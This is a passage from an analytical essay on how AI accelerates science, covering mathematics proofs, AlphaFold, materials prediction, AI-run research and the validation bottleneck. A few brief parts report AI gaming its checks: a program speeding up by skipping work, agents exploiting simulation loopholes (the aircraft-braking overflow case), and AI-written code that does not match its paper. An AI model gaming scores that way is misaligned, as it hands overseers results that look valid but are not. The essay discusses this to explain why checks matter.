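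The workshop accepted 70% of submissions (the main conference accepted 32%), so about two of three typical papers would get in. Only one of the AI's three did, but three papers are too few to conclude much, since three typical ones would do no better about a fifth of the time. People also selected the most promising work at each stage, checking that the idea fitted the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was right, but they didn't edit the papers. The test therefore shows that an AI scientist can produce a complete, competent minor paper, but gives little indication of how often. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The system's common faults include undeveloped ideas, code that doesn't do what the paper describes, and inaccurate citations.

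These papers date from early 2025, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026), models in early 2025 could reliably complete software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person about an hour and a half. A year later, that had risen to 12 hours.

### Generating many answers and scoring them

A computer can score the answers to some research problems directly, without a reviewer. Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system for such problems, in May 2025. A person gives it a starting program and a second program that scores any version of the first. A language model proposes changes to some of the best versions so far. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new version and keeps the good ones for the next round. Most changes make the program worse, but this hardly matters because bad versions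 are easy to discard.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Computers constantly perform this operation on larger tables. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

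Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and tries to speed it up as much as it can, but every faster version has to pass tests showing that it still works correctly. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 the company's best model made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

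The method depends on quick checks. If one candidate in 10,000 is a real improvement, a computer that checks one per second can test 10,000 in under three hours. The same search takes about 27 years when each check requires a day at a laboratory bench. This limit on progress, set by the cost and time of testing ideas in the real world, is called the validation bottleneck. A laboratory cannot make up for bad proposals by testing millions of candidates, though a better model helps by proposing fewer bad ones.

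The score also has to measure what people want. A program can become faster by skipping part of its work, so Anthropic's test includes correctness checks. Whoever writes the scoring program decides what counts as success before the search begins. Two rival firms with the same AI might write different scoring programs and so find different things.

### Three results in mathematics

Mathematical results can be very cheap to check, and AI had some of its greatest successes there in 2026.

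In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. Specifically, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would be less than n^(1+δ) once n was large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and arbitrarily large n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

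Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with an infinite sequence of larger number systems, whose richer symmetries create many more pairs at the right distance. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the mathematical tools already existed, although their use on this problem appears to be new. Perhaps most experts believed Erdős was right and so had little reason to spend months on an elaborate counterexample.

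People did little to find this proof. OpenAI gave the model, which it had not built specifically for mathematics, a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model produced the proof in one attempt. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, names one person who ran the model and two who verified the result. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how nine mathematicians then simplified and generalized the argument. Sawin, for example, noticed after reading the proof that a single prime number could replace several that the model had used. Outsiders could make these improvements because OpenAI had published the proof. A controller that kept such a proof secret would have had to make them itself.

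The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point in space to another point. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first one. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which Baez (2026) wrote out as follows:

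F(x, y, z) = ( y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y )

The determinant of F is −2 everywhere. But F sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three different points. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the three points by hand.

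*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), reports that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question, and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. The three researchers independently verified the counterexample with proof-checking software, and other computer verifications appeared on the day of the announcement.

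### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It implies that a smooth formula estimating the number of primes below any given number is never off by much more than the square root of that number. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

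Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since his student days and had tried to learn every technique that might be relevant. In October he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. He guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem, and he writes that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude did much of the technical work in areas where he had little mastery.

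This approach differed greatly from the one behind the unit distance result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a journalist who compared Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. AI can therefore settle some open problems with almost no help, but its most famous proof so far also drew on a specialist who knew where to look.

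Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified that the library's statement of the hypothesis was correct and that dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. They also certified that two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and that several separately written checkers had then accepted the proof. One of these checkers went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

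Proofs in ordinary prose take far longer to check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result that a colleague had written without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the posting, readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. So AI can also speed up this slower kind of checking, at least for finding mistakes.

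Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from that week by how well people understood them and put this one last. The other two, on equations for fluid flow, came with papers that people can read. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version of the Riemann proof that AI had helped shorten to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the proof, but the guide's central step still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. An earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was easier to understand, and human experts had worked through it by October, according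 to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Checkers this reliable remove one argument for rivalry. Sah and Stiglitz's case for having several judges depends on judges making mistakes, and several independent checkers will almost never all accept a false proof. A controller that uses them would not reject a correct proof because its managers disliked the idea. It could still refuse to look for the proof, because checking proofs does not show which theorems are worth proving.

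### Hypotheses that worked in the laboratory

In biology, an AI's idea has to be confirmed by an experiment on living material. Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. The system uses several copies of a language model to propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, asked it for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue. It suggested three groups of drugs that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Peltz chose two other drug targets himself.

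His laboratory tested all five on miniature livers grown from human cells and treated with a substance that causes scarring. Drugs from two of the AI's three groups reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. Neither of Peltz's choices worked. The result is encouraging for the AI, but the comparison was very small. If exactly two of the five options were going to work, there was a 30% chance that both would be among the AI's three by luck alone. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, was already approved as a cancer treatment, so doctors know a good deal about its safety.

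Robin, which the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in May 2025, handled more of the research cycle. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. After reading the literature, Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analyzed the results. It then proposed an experiment to find which genes one promising drug affected, and used what it had learned to choose more drugs. In this second round, ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan, made the cells clear more debris.

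Robin produced the hypotheses, experimental plans and analysis, while people did all the bench work. Self-driving laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments that software chooses, could do some of that work. Both systems' findings were confirmed in cells in a dish, but many treatments that work in cells fail in patients. Both also chose among existing drugs, which made testing much quicker than for a new molecule.

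### AI research inside the AI companies

The leading AI companies also use AI to develop AI. They are in the best position to measure how well that works, though they also benefit from impressive numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark think the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

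In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how their output compared with what they could have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. These are people's impressions of their own work, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has worked out a way to convert the increase in code into an increase in research. Researchers also read, think and discuss, and AI may not speed those things up as much. METR's formula for the overall gain, U, is:

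U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other kinds of work. When σ is close to 1, an eightfold increase in code means that coding is eight times faster, and the overall gain is 8 to the power β. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding would now get about 2.8 times as much research done, and those who spent a quarter of it would get about 1.7 times as much done. Changing σ to 0.5 or 2 makes little difference to either result. Both estimates are too high if the additional code is less useful than the old code, as Favaro and Clark suspect.

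In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the work might never have happened without AI. Claude also helped when a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. It found the single setting responsible in about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally have taken two or three days.

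Anthropic has also had AI agents run a whole research project. The agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, closing half the gap would mean reaching 70%.

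Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97%. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. Their result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so an excellent score on a cheap test was only partial evidence of how well the approach would work on those models.

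OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model (adjust its behavior after the main training). OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the unit distance result that people still choose the important problems, interpret the results and decide what to pursue next. Anthropic similarly says its staff are still better than Claude at picking worthwhile problems, deciding whether to believe a result and recognizing when to abandon an approach.

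Clark published a joint statement signed by chief scientists and cofounders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

The table below puts several fields in rough order, from the cheapest results to check to the most expensive.

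| Field | How people check a result | Usual time for a check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit examples in mathematics | Arithmetic, by hand or computer | Minutes | The Jacobian counterexample |
| Algorithms and code | Run the program, time it and test its output | Seconds to hours | AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling rule |
| Proofs written in Lean | Run several independent proof checkers | Minutes to about a day | The Riemann hypothesis |
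| Machine learning | Train and test models | Hours to weeks, and longer at full size | Weak models supervising strong ones |
| Proofs written in prose | Specialists read them, increasingly with AI's help | Days to months | The unit distance counterexample |
| Cell biology | Experiments on living cells | Weeks to months | Drugs for liver fibrosis |
| Medicine | Trials on patients | Years | Whether ripasudil prevents blindness |
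| New kinds of product | Build them and see whether customers want them | Often years | The office copier |

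## What does AlphaFold show about breakthroughs by direction?

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, which biologists had worked on for about fifty years. Two of the team's leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold 2 is probably AI's best example so far of a directed breakthrough, a major discovery by an organization that chose the target in advance and concentrated its resources on it. If one company could do this for proteins, a controller might hope to do it in one field after another. Whether this is realistic depends on how much of the success came from DeepMind and how much from the many laboratories whose results it used.

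### The shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers want to know its shape. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called protease to copy itself. Biologists worked out the enzyme's structure in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit into it and block it. Regulators approved the first of these drugs, saquinavir, in 1995.

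Finding a protein's shape costs much more than finding the order of its amino acids, which researchers can read from DNA. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report that a single structure can take months or years of laboratory work and cost $100,000 or more. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out its shape from the resulting pattern. Databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but experiments have revealed the shapes of fewer than one in a thousand. Computers can't try every possible shape either, because a chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10^47 of them, and checking 10^13 a second would take far longer than the age of the universe.

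### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from how proteins have evolved. Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes even when their sequences differ. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, for instance, the protein may work badly until its neighbor becomes smaller. Two positions that keep changing together across many species are therefore probably in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain. Researchers were already using this idea by around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, a short history of the field.

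*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system uses these clues. AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain. It keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, to store what it has worked out about how the two are placed relative to each other.

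Both tables then pass through 48 blocks of a neural network, and each block uses each table to update the other. The blocks also push the pairs toward a consistent geometry. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so the network adjusts each side of the triangle using the other two.

The last part of the network builds the protein's shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and calculates how to move and turn each one. The system feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it. It also estimates, from 0 to 100, how accurately it has placed each amino acid, so users know which parts to trust.

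The network learned to do this from structures that laboratories had already solved. To get more examples, the team used a trained version to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new version on these and the laboratory structures. This made the predictions considerably more accurate.

### The blind test

Biologists could tell how good AlphaFold 2 was because they already had a contest for predicting protein structures. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has taken place every two years since 1994. The organizers find proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published. Entrants predict the structures from the sequences alone, and the organizers compare the predictions with the experimental results.

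The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the prediction over the real structure as closely as it can and finds the percentages of amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages. A prediction with 50% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 77.5. The assessors had long treated a prediction that scored 90 as equivalent in accuracy to an experiment.

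Until 2016 the winning team's average score was rarely above 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best system. CASP's founder, John Moult, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, along with 365,000 predicted structures that anyone could download, and a year later it had published more than 200 million. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, which is proprietary, unlike AlphaFold 2. It more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of these predictions, and it also estimates how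 tightly a molecule will bind to its target.

### What DeepMind had and what others supplied

The problem suited a single directed team unusually well. The goal had stayed the same for decades, nobody disputed what a correct answer would look like, and CASP scored the predictions. Laboratories had solved the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, which gave the network plenty of training data. DeepMind also had the money and computing power to train large networks repeatedly and to add hundreds of thousands of predicted structures to the training data.

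The history of CASP is good evidence for direction. Rival groups made slow progress for more than twenty years, and then a team at one company, DeepMind, beat them all at its first attempt. But concentrated resources came alongside other changes, since databases of DNA sequences had grown enormously and machine learning had improved. DeepMind was also a newcomer that needed nobody's permission to enter. A controller in charge of all protein research in 2016 would have had to choose DeepMind, or a team like it, when the best scores were still around 40.

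DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that biologists founded in 1971. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, whereas more than 60,000 scientists have contributed data to the archive, according to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there before they can publish a paper about it. According to RCSB PDB, the US organization that helps run the archive, laboratories submitted more than 20,000 new entries in 2025, and the total passed 250,000 in February 2026.

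RCSB PDB estimates on its *Impact* page that replacing its archived structures would cost more than $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each of more than 200,000 structures. It has since raised the estimate to more than $23 billion. Both figures are rough and may be too high, because laboratories sometimes deposit hundreds of nearly identical structures on the same day, and the later ones presumably cost much less than the first. Hill and Stein removed such repeats from 234,092 entries, leaving 171,605. At $100,000 each, those would cost about $17 billion, and structures for the roughly 100,000 different proteins available to DeepMind would have cost about $10 billion.

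CASP was also other people's work. A controller could imitate it by withholding some results from its own teams and making the teams compete to predict those results. That is much easier once somebody has established what to measure and what score is good enough.

### Did the predictions replace experiments?

AlphaFold 2 has not yet put many crystallographers out of work, though it might have. Hill and Stein counted the structures laboratories deposited from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline after DeepMind released its predictions. More than 60% of the structures near the end of that period came from data researchers had collected after the release, so the laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

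One reason specialists still do experiments is that AlphaFold's predictions are not perfect. In a comparison of about 100 structures, roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a biologist may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached. Hill and Stein also mention the possibility that specialists keep doing experiments because that is what they are trained to do. They cite Qian (2026), which found that within narrow classes of proteins, researchers have moved away from those that AlphaFold predicts very well.

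AlphaFold's predictions have made some experiments easier. An X-ray pattern is simpler to interpret if researchers can start from a similar structure, and before 2021 that structure had to come from earlier laboratory work. By early 2024, AlphaFold had supplied the starting point for more than half of the structures solved this way when the protein had no close relative in the archive, and for about 10% when it did.

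Hill and Stein then looked at the effect on the rest of biology. They compared proteins whose structures had been solved experimentally with proteins whose structures had not, because a predicted structure adds much more information about the unsolved ones. They counted the papers about each of roughly 547,000 proteins, around 8% of which were already solved, and left out papers that only reported structures. After the release, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, and by 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. But the unsolved proteins had started with only about a ninth to an eighteenth as many papers each, so a large percentage increase means fairly few extra papers.

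AlphaFold helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory discover how zebrafish eggs recognize sperm. The laboratory already knew that fertilization requires Bouncer, a protein on the egg's surface. AlphaFold's predicted structure for Tmem81, a little-known sperm protein, led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other proteins join together and attach to Bouncer. Experiments confirmed this.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also found a move toward unfamiliar proteins. The share of laboratory projects that studied a new kind of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than the old trend predicted. The change was concentrated among papers that cited AlphaFold and among proteins whose structures it predicted with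 high confidence, which makes a coincidence less likely.

This may seem surprising, since AI learns from existing data and could easily keep researchers on familiar ground. Sun and colleagues explain it with a ratio:

r(z) = h_after(z) / h_before(z)

Here z is how far a project is from what people already know, h is the researcher's estimate of its chance of success, and r is h after the tool became available divided by h before. Suppose a tool raises the chance from 80% to 88% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% for a strange one. Then r is 1.1 for the first and 3 for the second, so the strange protein becomes relatively more attractive. A tool for which r falls as z rises would instead concentrate research where there is already plenty of it.

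A larger estimate of AlphaFold's effect needs more caution. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than comparable researchers who did not. But productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, which would also explain why the total number of structures barely changed. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept full control of the method and the report.

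Most of these benefits came from outsiders, who could use the predictions because DeepMind had published them. Mathematicians could improve OpenAI's unit distance proof for a similar reason. A controller that kept such a tool to itself would have to think of Pauli's question and thousands of others. With enough AI scientists, it might think of many of them, but it would still need somebody to run the experiments.

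### From shapes to drugs

Drug research has been slower to benefit. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules attach to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. They found no increase for proteins with newly predicted structures, though their estimate is imprecise and companies keep many such tests private. They suspect biologists first have to find out what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease.

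Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded within Google's parent company in 2021, is the most direct attempt to turn AlphaFold into medicines. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on November 17 that it had raised $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion. It reported good preclinical results, including in its own cancer and immunology programs, but its first drug candidates had not yet reached clinical trials. The company aimed to start its first trials by the end of 2026, having earlier aimed for the end of 2025, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

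Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, so five years is not slow for a new drug company. But a drug also has to reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough and avoid poisoning the patient, and those problems have no public archive of a quarter of a million worked examples. Drug companies hold a lot of the relevant data. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Isomorphic agreed to work on a cancer treatment with the drug company MSD (known as Merck in the United States), which will contribute its own data. A controller that owned every drug company would not need such agreements, which is an example of the coordination gain in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model.

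### Materials without an agreed score

DeepMind's work on new materials went less smoothly. In November 2023 its researchers reported that their GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which nearly 400,000 were stable. They described this as a tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

GNoME could check its candidates by calculation. A compound counts as stable if breaking up into other compounds would not lower its energy, and quantum mechanics gives a good estimate of the energies. Stability is therefore a clear score, but Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* that a predicted material should be new, possible to make and of some use. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

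About 11% of the predicted stable structures were plainly impractical because they contained highly radioactive elements. More than 18,000 contained scarce ones such as actinium (a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it). Another 23,500 or so contained others, such as plutonium.

A less obvious problem affects many more of them. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero, at which each kind of atom can have its own fixed place in the crystal. At the temperatures where chemists make most materials, very similar metals such as terbium and samarium mix at random. An apparently new, ordered structure may therefore be a disordered version of a known one.

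Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten of the stable structures at random and found a known counterpart for every one. Ten is too small a sample to show that almost nothing in the database is new. If a quarter of the entries had no known counterpart, a random sample of ten would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. A prediction with a known counterpart can also still be valuable, because a new combination of elements in a familiar structure can have useful properties. Cheetham and Seshadri called it impressive that GNoME had found one such combination, and they had earlier concluded that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring known compounds.

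The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "new" means. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind told The Register it stood by all the paper's claims. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, an article in Chemical & Engineering News, reports that by December 2025 critics were calling for a retraction, arguing that many of the crystals were duplicates. CASP avoids such disputes because experimenters have the answer before anyone makes a prediction, whereas for most of GNoME's materials nobody had an answer to compare with the prediction.

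### How many problems are like protein folding?

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can unlock progress when a field has a clearly defined bottleneck and existing data. Weather forecasting is another example, since meteorologists have decades of measurements and can check tomorrow's forecast by waiting a day. Much of mathematics and computing also qualifies. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such fields to advance faster than those that depend on physical tests. They work at Google DeepMind, so they have no obvious reason to play down what AI can do.

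The share of valuable problems that qualify is hard to estimate, but many new products clearly do not. In 1945 there was no archive of successful office copiers to learn from, and nobody could score Carlson's idea until customers had the machine. Some smaller problems in the project were more suitable, such as finding the right powder, because a laboratory can test powders directly. A controller could probably solve many such problems by direction and still misjudge whether anyone wanted the copier.

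A controller could try to create missing data, and the cost need not be prohibitive. Isomorphic's $7.7 billion is not far short of the roughly $10 billion that DeepMind's protein examples would have cost, and governments can spend more. The US government's Genesis Mission already aims to combine decades of federally funded data with national laboratories and supercomputers, according to Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?*.

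A controller might even collect better data than independent laboratories do. Before AlphaFold 2, biologists were increasingly choosing proteins from familiar families. A single controller could have chosen the proteins most useful for training a network.

Knowing what data to collect is harder. The laboratories that filled the Protein Data Bank were studying particular proteins for their own reasons, and when it opened in 1971 hardly anyone could have foreseen that a neural network would learn from it. A controller would have had to order the data decades before there was a use for them, or wait for the method and then spend years on experiments. The second option is more realistic now that the methods exist and a controller can look for fields that mainly lack data. It would still have to decide what to measure. Everyone agreed that proteins should be measured by their shape, but for a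 disease that nobody understands, working out what to measure may be part of the research.

Rivals can also build such an archive together. The laboratories behind the Protein Data Bank competed with one another, but they shared their structures because they could not publish otherwise. DeepMind could then use the archive without owning any of the laboratories. Drug companies do not have to share most of their internal data, so a controller would have a larger advantage over rivals in drug development than it would have had in protein folding.

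## Can simulation and robotic laboratories get round slow physical tests?

AI can now propose drugs, materials and experiments much faster than anyone can test them. In many fields, this validation bottleneck limits the pace of progress, whether one controller does the research or several rivals do. Simulation could replace some physical tests with calculations, and self-driving laboratories could use robots to do many of the rest. Both already work well for some problems, but they have helped much less with trials on patients, which are among the slowest tests.

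### What faster design saves

Suppose a drug program takes ten years, with three for designing the drug and seven for trials. If AI makes the design instant, the program still takes seven years, so it is about 1.4 times as fast. Halving the trials as well would cut it to three and a half years, or about 2.9 times as fast. Halving the trials alone would save three and a half years, compared with the three years saved by instant design.

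More generally, suppose design takes D years and testing takes V years, and AI makes them a and b times as fast. The whole program then speeds up by:

S = (D + V) / (D/a + V/b)

S stays below b(D + V)/V however large a becomes. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the same reasoning to an ordinary research project. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of the time, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

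Better design might help most by reducing failures, which the formula leaves out. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, an AI that raised the rate to one in five would double the number of successful drugs without shortening any trial.

A better first guess can also save years in the laboratory. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he described the problem to Google's AI co-scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the right one first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). The team would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed the answer, but it could have started with them. This is a single case that Google chose to publicize.

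Rivals with the same AI would get the same help with design. A controller can gain an advantage over them only by running more tests, running them faster or choosing them better.

### More ideas than tests

Many scientists say their research has already hit this limit. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

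Scientists spend some of the time that AI saves them checking its output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. Hall also notes that the study's researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Several of the study's leaders work for Google, which sells AI.

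The survey did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were, but Codreanu said in an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that many seemed worth considering. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a year is still better off with 1,000 ideas than with 100 if it can tell which are the best, but it gains nothing if it has to pick at random.

### Simulation as a filter

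Simulation has been very successful in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's GenCast predicts the weather up to 15 days ahead, more accurately and much faster than the leading conventional system. Google's *A new era of discovery* also describes NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with the physics of the atmosphere. It can simulate weather about 3,700 times as fast as a conventional model, covering 70,000 days in the time the conventional model takes to cover 19.

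Such comparisons can overstate AI's advantage if the conventional method is not the best available. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that when its author compared AI simulation methods in his own field with the best conventional ones, AI's advantage usually disappeared. Weather forecasters, however, can check their predictions against the actual weather every day.

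Simulations are less reliable when people use them to search for something new, because the search may exploit the simulation's mistakes. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Feldt used an automated search to design a braking system for planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The search soon found designs with nearly perfect scores. They braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the program to store, and the program recorded it as zero. In a real plane, the force would have been catastrophic. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes the case. GNoME's crystal predictions had a subtler problem of this kind, because they assumed a temperature of absolute zero.

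Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding such loopholes. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas before physical tests, not to replace the tests. Even an imperfect filter can save a lot of laboratory work. Suppose that one candidate material in 10,000 works, and that 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones pass the simulation. Out of a million candidates, 90 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones would pass. The laboratory would then need about 112 tests for each success, down from 10,000. If only 0.1% of the bad candidates passed, it would need about 12.

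Old data cannot fully replace experiments either. Health records might show that patients who took a certain drug lived longer, but doctors may have given it mainly to healthier patients. An AI can search millions of records for such patterns, but finding out whether the drug works usually requires giving it to some patients and not to others.

### Simulated customers

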